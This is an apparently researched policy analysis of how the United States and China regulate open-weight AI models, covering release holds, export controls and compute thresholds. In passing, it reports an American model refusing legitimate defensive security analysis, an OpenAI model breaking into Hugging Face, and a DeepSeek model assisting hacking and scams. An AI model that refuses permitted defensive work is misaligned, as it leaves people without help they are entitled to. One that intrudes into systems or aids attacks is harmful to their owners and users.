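Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* objects that the distillation policy would remove Anthropic's main open-weight competitors while sparing American and European ones. That is true, but a company whose models others have copied on a large scale would want such a policy even without that motive. Anthropic's interest is a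 reason to check its evidence carefully, but the proposal for safety tests doesn't depend on that evidence.

Moonshot also stood to lose potential income from the large American cloud companies. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially.

### What the government had done by December

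The Department of Homeland Security issued the main federal restriction on 24 July, during this debate, but did not publish it until October, almost three months later (Nagle 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The order required civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. It also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

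The order names only DeepSeek. Reuters reported in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. An agency could comply with the order and still keep that model. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries in federal systems, but Congress had not passed the bill by 19 October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

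As of mid-November, the administration was considering only a disclosure requirement for private companies. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as an attempt to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

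The two House committees that had investigated Chinese models wanted to go further. Their report of 20 November made 12 recommendations, including barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). At the start of December, the United States had a ban on one Chinese developer in civilian agencies and no general ban on private use.

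### What a ban could reach

A ban would work well against organisations that the government can inspect or refuse to pay, and hardly at all against anyone else.

| Who uses the Chinese model | What the government could do | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies and contractors | Exclude the model from purchases and order its removal | Products whose makers hide its origin or don't know it |
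| American cloud hosts and coding platforms | Forbid them to offer the model | Hosts abroad |
| Banks and operators of critical infrastructure | Warn them, or forbid sensitive uses | Unlabelled models inside suppliers' software |
| Companies that run their own copies | Require disclosure or forbid commercial use | Copies that nobody reports |
| Criminals and users abroad | Very little | Almost all use |

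Cloud hosts are the most effective target because most users have to rent access to the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Smaller Chinese models fit on a single machine, so a hosting ban would not stop anyone from running them.

The Commerce Department already has a programme that could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents. In 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of internet-connected car technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The department could follow the first precedent by naming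 developers such as Moonshot, or the second by defining which models and uses a rule covers.

Such rules could protect American users from defects in the models themselves. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The security company CrowdStrike found that prompts on subjects Beijing considers politically sensitive made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A hospital can avoid those flaws by dropping the model, whatever other users do, but only if it knows that it is using the model. The House committees therefore recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. The list's accuracy would depend on suppliers' honesty.

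A ban would do much less to stop attackers. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees present this as an early warning for the United States. The attack is a good reason to strengthen banks' defences, but an American ban would have hindered the attacker only if the model was running on an American host.

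Banning American hosts could even make some misuse harder to notice if criminals moved to foreign hosts or private machines. Gomes warns that access limits in general can have this effect.

A strict ban could also deprive defenders of a useful tool. After an OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the site's staff asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion. It refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking. The staff then used GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. A strict ban would have removed that option, although an American open-weight model, or a closed one with special access for defenders, might have worked just as well.

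*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model onto the American market if it passes tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The same tests would apply to domestic and foreign developers, and the results would help buyers even if Moonshot refused to take part. The proposal also relies on withdrawing a model if later tests reveal a danger, but regulators could enforce a withdrawal only against companies that host or sell it.

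Losing the American market would not necessarily slow Chinese developers much either. In July, Moonshot had more customers than its computers could serve, so it could have replaced some of the Americans it lost. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* supports restrictions on the use of Chinese models, but predicts that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation would have a more lasting effect by making the next model harder to build.

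## Whether foreign developers and governments follow

An American release limit would be worth much more if it also led foreign developers to withhold their weights for longer. But nearly all of them would have to follow, because a capability becomes openly available as soon as one developer releases it. A delay by Z.ai alone would matter only if no other open-weight developer had reached the capability yet.

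A foreign developer might delay releasing a model's weights because it is copying a rival's safety practice, because its own government fears the model, because the two governments have made a deal, or because it earns more by selling access first. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, but they depend on American policy to different degrees.

| Why the developer waits | What decides the length of the hold | If American limits ended |
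|---|---|---|
| It imitates a safety practice | How dangerous the model looks in tests | Holds might continue for a while, then shrink |
| Its government sees a security risk | The risk to that country | Little change |
| The governments have a deal | What the other side does | Holds would end |
| Waiting is good business | Launch schedules and income from hosting | Little change |

A foreign limit on releases is clearly an effect of an American limit only if it came about through imitation or a deal. If a government acted because of security fears, its limit is partly an effect if American restrictions alerted it to the danger.

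### Z.ai's two-week hold

The clearest case is GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical. The company then published the weights.

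The danger was at least partly real. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. No other open-weight model seems to have come close, so the hold probably delayed open access to this level of skill.

Z.ai's hold also resembled Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview four months earlier, in April. Z.ai, a Chinese company that competes on openness, gave the same reason for waiting and let vetted defenders use the model first. It has now said publicly that such a model needs a safety review, so it would be more awkward for the company to publish a more dangerous one without a review.

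But a gap of about two weeks between launch and weights was not unusual for a Chinese developer.

| Model | Launch | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August (planned) | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |

Z.ai's safety review delayed publication by about three days if the company would otherwise have kept to Moonshot's timing, or by 14 days if it would have published at once. Moonshot's own delay before publishing barely changed after Z.ai set its example.

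Z.ai also announced the length of the hold before it had finished testing. A review can prevent harm only if a bad result would postpone the release, and fixing the date in advance suggests that Z.ai didn't expect a bad result. Fasano and colleagues later found that the safeguards that resulted from the review were weak.

The public could still use the model during the hold. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it as available to subscribers from $18 a month and through Z.ai's API while the weights were still due. The security partners may have had a version with fewer safeguards. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the main model. Releasing Flash first is reasonable if it is much worse at hacking, but it also fits an ordinary launch in which a company withholds the weights of its best model a little longer.

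The American restrictions have lasted much longer than Z.ai's 14-day hold. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, and Anthropic had been limiting access to its Mythos models for 129 days when Z.ai announced its hold. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company known for publishing weights can't withhold them indefinitely without changing its business. The hold did not reassure OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

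GLM-5.3 is therefore fair evidence that the idea of staged access has reached a Chinese developer, but weak evidence that American restraint lengthened a hold time. The Chinese government may also have influenced Z.ai's decision, since five weeks earlier the company had attended talks with officials about restricting advanced models.

### What the Chinese government has decided

Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as attending the talks, which also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. American models such as Mythos had reportedly made officials more anxious to protect China's own.

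*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, says the proposal mirrors the June order against Anthropic. The timing is consistent with that, although Washington had already lifted the order. But penalties for theft protect Chinese companies from foreign rivals and do nothing about criminals who download a model legally. A government that wants to keep its best technology at home has reason to restrict access whether or not others do the same.

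Some of the Chinese proposals are also older than the American order. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that the Nankai University scholar Chen Bing presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would only have to file a notice before releasing basic models. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Chinese legal scholars have written about open-source AI in similar terms since at least 2024, which suggests they didn't need an American example.

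Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's launch, did not settle whether China would follow. Webster points out that Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness" in the first of his four points, and for security and controllability in the second. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 national plan that predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence of whether Xi wants companies to publish the most dangerous ones.

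Webster asks what might lead Beijing to stop a release. He doubts that Beijing fears dissidents using open models, because the state already monitors online communication closely. Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible trigger, but only if some attacker already has the skill, hardware and motive and lacks only a better open model. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also change officials' minds, though they could still require safer training data instead of forbidding publication.

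His most important point for American policy is that a country slightly behind can watch the leader run into trouble first. Chinese experts told him that if a new kind of model causes an unexpected disaster, it will probably happen in the United States, and Beijing could then block similar releases. On this view, what American companies disclose about their models may influence China more than how long they withhold them. Waiting to see what goes wrong in the leading country is risky, because a model that seemed safe at release could turn out to be dangerous after people have downloaded it.

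A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason why officials are calm. Most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has the hardware, but it already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for hostile states but less convincing for criminals, who can rent a few machines and need only one attack to succeed.

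The main formal step was *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry on 16 October. It proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries asked for comments by 15 November.

China's commerce ministry explained a draft revision of the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports in an official interview, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Companies that publish AI technology as open source would receive automatic licences, usually as soon as they applied. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through an API, app or website, because the ministry doesn't count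 this as exporting the model.

The June order against Anthropic cut foreigners off from hosted models. The Chinese draft instead covers the transfer of the technology itself, which nobody can reverse, and leaves hosted access alone. For now, though, automatic licences would add almost nothing to hold times. The outcome for a model such as GLM-5.3 probably depends on how officials classify its hacking skill. Z.ai could expect a licence at once if they call it vulnerability discovery, but might not be able to publish at all if they call it malicious code generation.

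The ministry said it had drawn on international practice, and that all major economies now have export controls of some kind. This is the most direct official evidence of imitation, but the ministry uses the same passage to justify controls on biomedicine and solar panels, so it isn't a response to American AI policy in particular. The ministry's specific worry about AI is that "non-state actors" could obtain these tools and attack critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues base their hope of Chinese cooperation on this shared interest.

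The announcement's registration rule took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they transfer any listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They have to state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price, which suits a sale better than a file anyone can download. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later. So the government could use registration to hold back releases, but the rule did not keep the strongest open-weight model off the internet.

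### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

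Neither the U.S.-China dialogue nor the incident channel requires anyone to withhold a model. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A warning after an attack could help both countries respond, but it would come too late to keep the model from the attacker.

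The plans for November came closer to release policy. Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If American and Chinese evaluators used similar tests, they could at least agree on which models are dangerous, which a later deal would require. But according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the US government doesn't want to adopt a restriction, it can hardly ask China to match it.

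Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and some participants wrote essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The essays give individual views, not an agreed text. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for deploying models, sharing information about people who try to misuse them, and emergency hotlines. Common guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal looks for the least restricted model in either country.

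The September channel resembles Chan's hotline. His guidelines would be harder to apply to open weights, because they rely partly on restricting what models will answer, and users can remove those restrictions from a downloaded copy. To address this, the guidelines would also have to cover training data or the decision to publish the weights.

The Chinese contributors support cooperation but want it to be narrow. Qi Haotian favours small steps on specific dangers, such as AI-assisted work on pathogens, and opposes broad limits on the spread of capabilities because they could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng writes that cooperation should aim to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors without constraining either country's AI development. He thinks a bilateral agreement would be only a start, since people seeking to misuse AI could turn to developers in other countries.

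Zheng also notes that earlier official talks achieved little. The first government dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had no substantive outcome. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which required both sides to give up little. A rule against publishing certain weights would require bigger concessions, mostly from China, because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

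### The market that restraint leaves open

Critics of American limits predict that Chinese companies will take the customers American developers give up, rather than adopt similar limits. Just Security adds that open models will probably become part of the world's basic digital infrastructure, so the country that supplies them will also influence the standards for that infrastructure.

Z.ai's history supports this. Its flagship model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous through open release and still earn money from its API. He added that Z.ai has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there won't accept a Chinese company's API. Z.ai clearly imitated DeepSeek's openness, but no Chinese company has said that an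 American safety practice changed its strategy in the same way.

The Chinese government also gains from open-weight releases. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises developing countries help with AI. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. If Beijing agrees, it has more to gain from Chinese open releases each time an American model is kept off the market.

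This prediction is most convincing for limits that remove whole models from sale, and weaker for narrow limits. An airline that wants a customer service agent doesn't need a model that can attack a browser, so a developer could remove or delay that skill and lose few customers. Z.ai evidently thought a two-week delay was acceptable.

Developers may also keep model weights closed for commercial reasons, so closed releases are not reliable evidence of a safety norm. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks this was most likely because Alibaba, as a large cloud provider, has the hardware to serve customers itself and wants to sell them other services. Within months, Alibaba went back to releasing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, and sought a share of other hosts' revenue. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

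### Biological weapons in 1969

In at least one case, a country restrained itself before an international agreement was reached. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence, without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union had wanted to negotiate on chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

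One argument for the decision applies closely to AI. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, warned that the American programme was developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could later copy. A leading country that stops work on a dangerous technology gives others less to learn from, much as a company that withholds a model gives its rivals less to distil.

But the United States could easily do without the biological weapons Nixon gave up, because it had nuclear weapons and military planners doubted that germs would be reliable in war. An AI company that withholds its best model loses income at once. Britain had also proposed a treaty before Nixon's announcement, so the renunciation was not the only cause of the convention. And the convention came more than two years after the announcement, whereas open-weight developers catch up within months. Release limits would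 have to last through several generations of models to give negotiators that much time.

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty had no inspection system, and Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings–Tsinghua essays, notes that governments have still not managed to create one. Laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear programmes, which have large, distinctive facilities.

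A promise not to publish weights would be easier to check than a promise not to make weapons. If Moonshot broke it, the model would appear on the internet. The hard part would be deciding which models the promise covers and whether a supposed leak was deliberate. A promise not to develop a capability would be as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons. The precedent therefore gives some hope for an agreement on releases, but much less for one that covers secret development.

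### How to recognise a norm

A single two-week hold is only weak evidence that a developer is following a norm rather than an ordinary launch schedule. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and a hold of this length has a 90% chance of occurring under a norm and a 50% chance under an ordinary schedule. Observing the hold should then raise confidence in the norm from 50% to only 64%. A three-month hold with a 30% chance under a norm and a 5% chance under an ordinary schedule would be stronger evidence, raising confidence from 50% to 86%.

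Both the length of a delay and how a developer handles it help show whether the developer is following a safety norm. A developer that follows one can be expected to say in advance which test results would delay a release, and to miss a planned date when a model fails. It can also be expected to hold back a model that is good at hacking for longer than an equally advanced one that isn't. It would be especially strong evidence if Moonshot or DeepSeek delayed a release while losing customers to a rival, since neither a launch schedule nor a wish for publicity would explain that.

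To show that the norm came from abroad, researchers would also need evidence of where the idea started. Internal documents or interviews might show that Z.ai's staff had studied Anthropic's access programme before planning their own. If several Chinese companies adopted similar holds just after a meeting at the commerce ministry, an official instruction would be the more likely cause. If the US government relaxed its limits while Chinese developers kept theirs, that would be evidence against a deal, but it could mean either that the developers had come to accept the practice themselves or that the Chinese government had its own reasons to insist on it.

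## Whether compute controls keep their leverage

Chip controls don't require Beijing's cooperation. Even if Moonshot and Z.ai keep publishing their weights, the United States can restrict the processors they use to build and run models. But chip controls can't remove an ability from a model that people have already downloaded, so the value of the controls depends on what else people need chips for.

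### Training a model and using it

A developer first trains a base model on a very large amount of text, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then adds particular skills. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of both stages without owning any of the chips that produced it. Chip controls therefore can't reduce what a published model can already do, and can only slow the training of the next base model or further training that would improve the current one.

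Running a model takes chips too, even when its weights are public. One copy of Kimi K3 would barely fit in the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. One copy can answer many users at once, but an organisation running thousands of copies to search the world's software for flaws would need tens of thousands of chips.

A patient individual needs far less. According to noze, a program called colibri runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of ordinary memory by reading most of the model from disk as it runs, though this is slow. Renting proper hardware is also affordable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Controls on data-centre chips won't stop a criminal who needs one exploit, though they can limit how many a large organisation looks for at once.

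A developer that sells access to its model needs chips to serve every paying customer. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese approach as giving the weights away and selling products and services around them. A chip shortage hurts those sales but does not limit distribution of the weights, because hosts in other countries can serve the model on their own machines. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Western hardware produced most of the output of DeepSeek's models.

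In the earliest-release model, chip controls delay a foreign developer's arrival date *r*ᵢ but may shorten its hold time *h*ᵢ, because a company short of chips has more reason to let others host its model.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old, so a restriction on this year's sales matters more than the chips that China bought before the controls.

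China's main domestic supplier is Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so the total computing power of its output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) compared with 23 million. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The gap is probably wider in practice than on paper because Huawei's software is less mature.

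Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

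American policy on selling chips to China changed direction twice in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include a laboratory test of every shipment and a list of any remote users in China and several other countries.

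Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but few chips arrived. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had shipped. Shipments were small even though Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

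Beijing was the main obstacle, and by August it was issuing its own import licences case by case. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

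On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, put this remote capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the first figure is right, Chinese companies could rent more computing power than Huawei made that year. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. An export lawyer told the site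 that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

A new American rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap by stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre can't buy chips for a Brazilian customer and then rent them to Alibaba. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

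The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100s predates this rule, so the figure for 2027 could be much lower. Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves them out of its totals but cites an estimate of more than 100,000 for 2024. It says smuggling probably couldn't supply the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the largest American companies.

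### How fast a compute threshold decays

Governments sometimes use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to control. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed this category of weights from the export controls.

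By then the threshold was already out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule based on 10^26 operations would have missed these models. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

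A short calculation shows how quickly such a threshold loses its meaning. Suppose a fixed capability takes *C*₀ operations to train today, and algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year. After *t* years it takes:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

The requirement therefore falls by a factor of *k* in ln *k* / ln *g* years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months.

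| Months from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 90-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 15 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 31 | 10^24 | 320 |
| 46 | 10^23 | 32 |

The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. A government can probably notice an organisation that assembles 32,000 advanced chips, but it has little chance of finding everyone who owns 32.

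The November rule also has a threshold. It applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives companies from the listed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also accounts for numerical precision. That is about 760 H100s. A cluster just below the limit would need more than a year for a run of 10^25 operations, but only about 38 days for one of 10^24. On the sixfold estimate, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would be within such a cluster's reach by mid-2029. BIS could lower the limit, but it would then have to inspect many more data centres.

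The sixfold rate may be too high for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If most progress works this way, the requirement would fall more slowly in the lower rows of the table. But Ho and colleagues made their estimate before the advances of 2026. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year, each row takes 12 months instead of 15.

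Running costs are falling even faster than training requirements. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. That price reflects smaller models, better chips and price competition as well as better algorithms, so its rate of decline can't replace *g* in the calculation above.

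Individual prices can fall much faster than that average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. A shortage of chips therefore limits a fixed task less each year. If one year's budget pays for 1,000 attempts to break into a network, the same budget could pay for about 13,000 a year later.

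### What a shortage of chips still slows

Chinese developers already have enough chips for a final training run like Anthropic's. At the efficiency used in the table, the Horinger site alone could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. If Huawei's software halved that efficiency, it would take about ten. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Chinese chips still cause problems, though. According to SemiAnalysis, using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

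A laboratory needs chips for the final training run and for the many experiments its researchers run to find out which ideas work. Most of those ideas fail. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better algorithms drive progress and experiments produce better algorithms, a laboratory with few chips will make fewer discoveries. It can copy other laboratories' discoveries, which helps it follow the leader closely but not overtake it.

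The size of the lag is consistent with this. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. If Chinese developers had the same algorithms but only a seventh of the compute for each training run, the sixfold rate implies that they would reach a given capability about 13 months late. The measured lag is only two to seven months. Chinese developers probably make up some of the difference by using distillation, by using rented or smuggled chips, and by concentrating their compute on a few models. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers. The national totals therefore overstate how far the controls hold back the best Chinese models, though the lag might be even shorter without the controls.

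Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, without a new base model. According to noze, the number of ExploitGym tasks the model solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105. The benchmark has 869 tasks, which involve building exploits for ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. Controls that slow only the largest pretraining runs wouldn't have prevented this gain.

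But post-training needs chips too. Reinforcement learning requires a great many attempts at each task. Producing them is much like running a model for customers, and a developer can spread the work over several data centres or older chips more easily than pretraining. A general chip shortage would slow this work, but a rule that counts only pretraining operations would not cover it.

The same problem affects one proposal for slowing frontier AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies set limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. They would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The measure wouldn't distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, although one is much better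 at hacking.

Compute controls therefore lose leverage over time when the aim is to keep a fixed capability from spreading. They may delay the first Chinese model that has it, but the number of chips needed to train such a model keeps falling, and once someone publishes the weights, others can get the capability without training a model at all. Toner found this weakness in fixed-capability targets.

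Compute controls keep more of their leverage at the frontier. When algorithms improve for everyone, the developer with the most chips can use the improvements to build a stronger model, so it keeps its advantage even as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If AI systems come to do more of the research, the number of copies a laboratory can run will affect how quickly it builds its next model, and a shortage of chips for running models would then slow training progress too.

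Compute controls also limit how widely a country can use AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's larger stock of chips would matter for its economy and security even if Chinese models became equally good. A country with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many copies of a similar model. Falling prices let both countries run more copies without changing that ratio. The ratio may be what matters in military or economic competition, but it helps a hospital under attack only if someone uses the extra compute to defend the hospital.

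### The right chokepoints

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A good chokepoint is a step that many developers or users depend on and only a few suppliers control. Published weights don't qualify, because anyone with a copy can supply others. The links in the chip supply chain vary widely in how well they meet this definition.

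Chipmaking machines are probably the most durable chokepoint. American controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own before 2030. Without them, China's leading chipmaker can't pack transistors as densely as its Taiwanese rival. Just Security argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, but accepts that controls on manufacturing equipment still impose real costs and delays.

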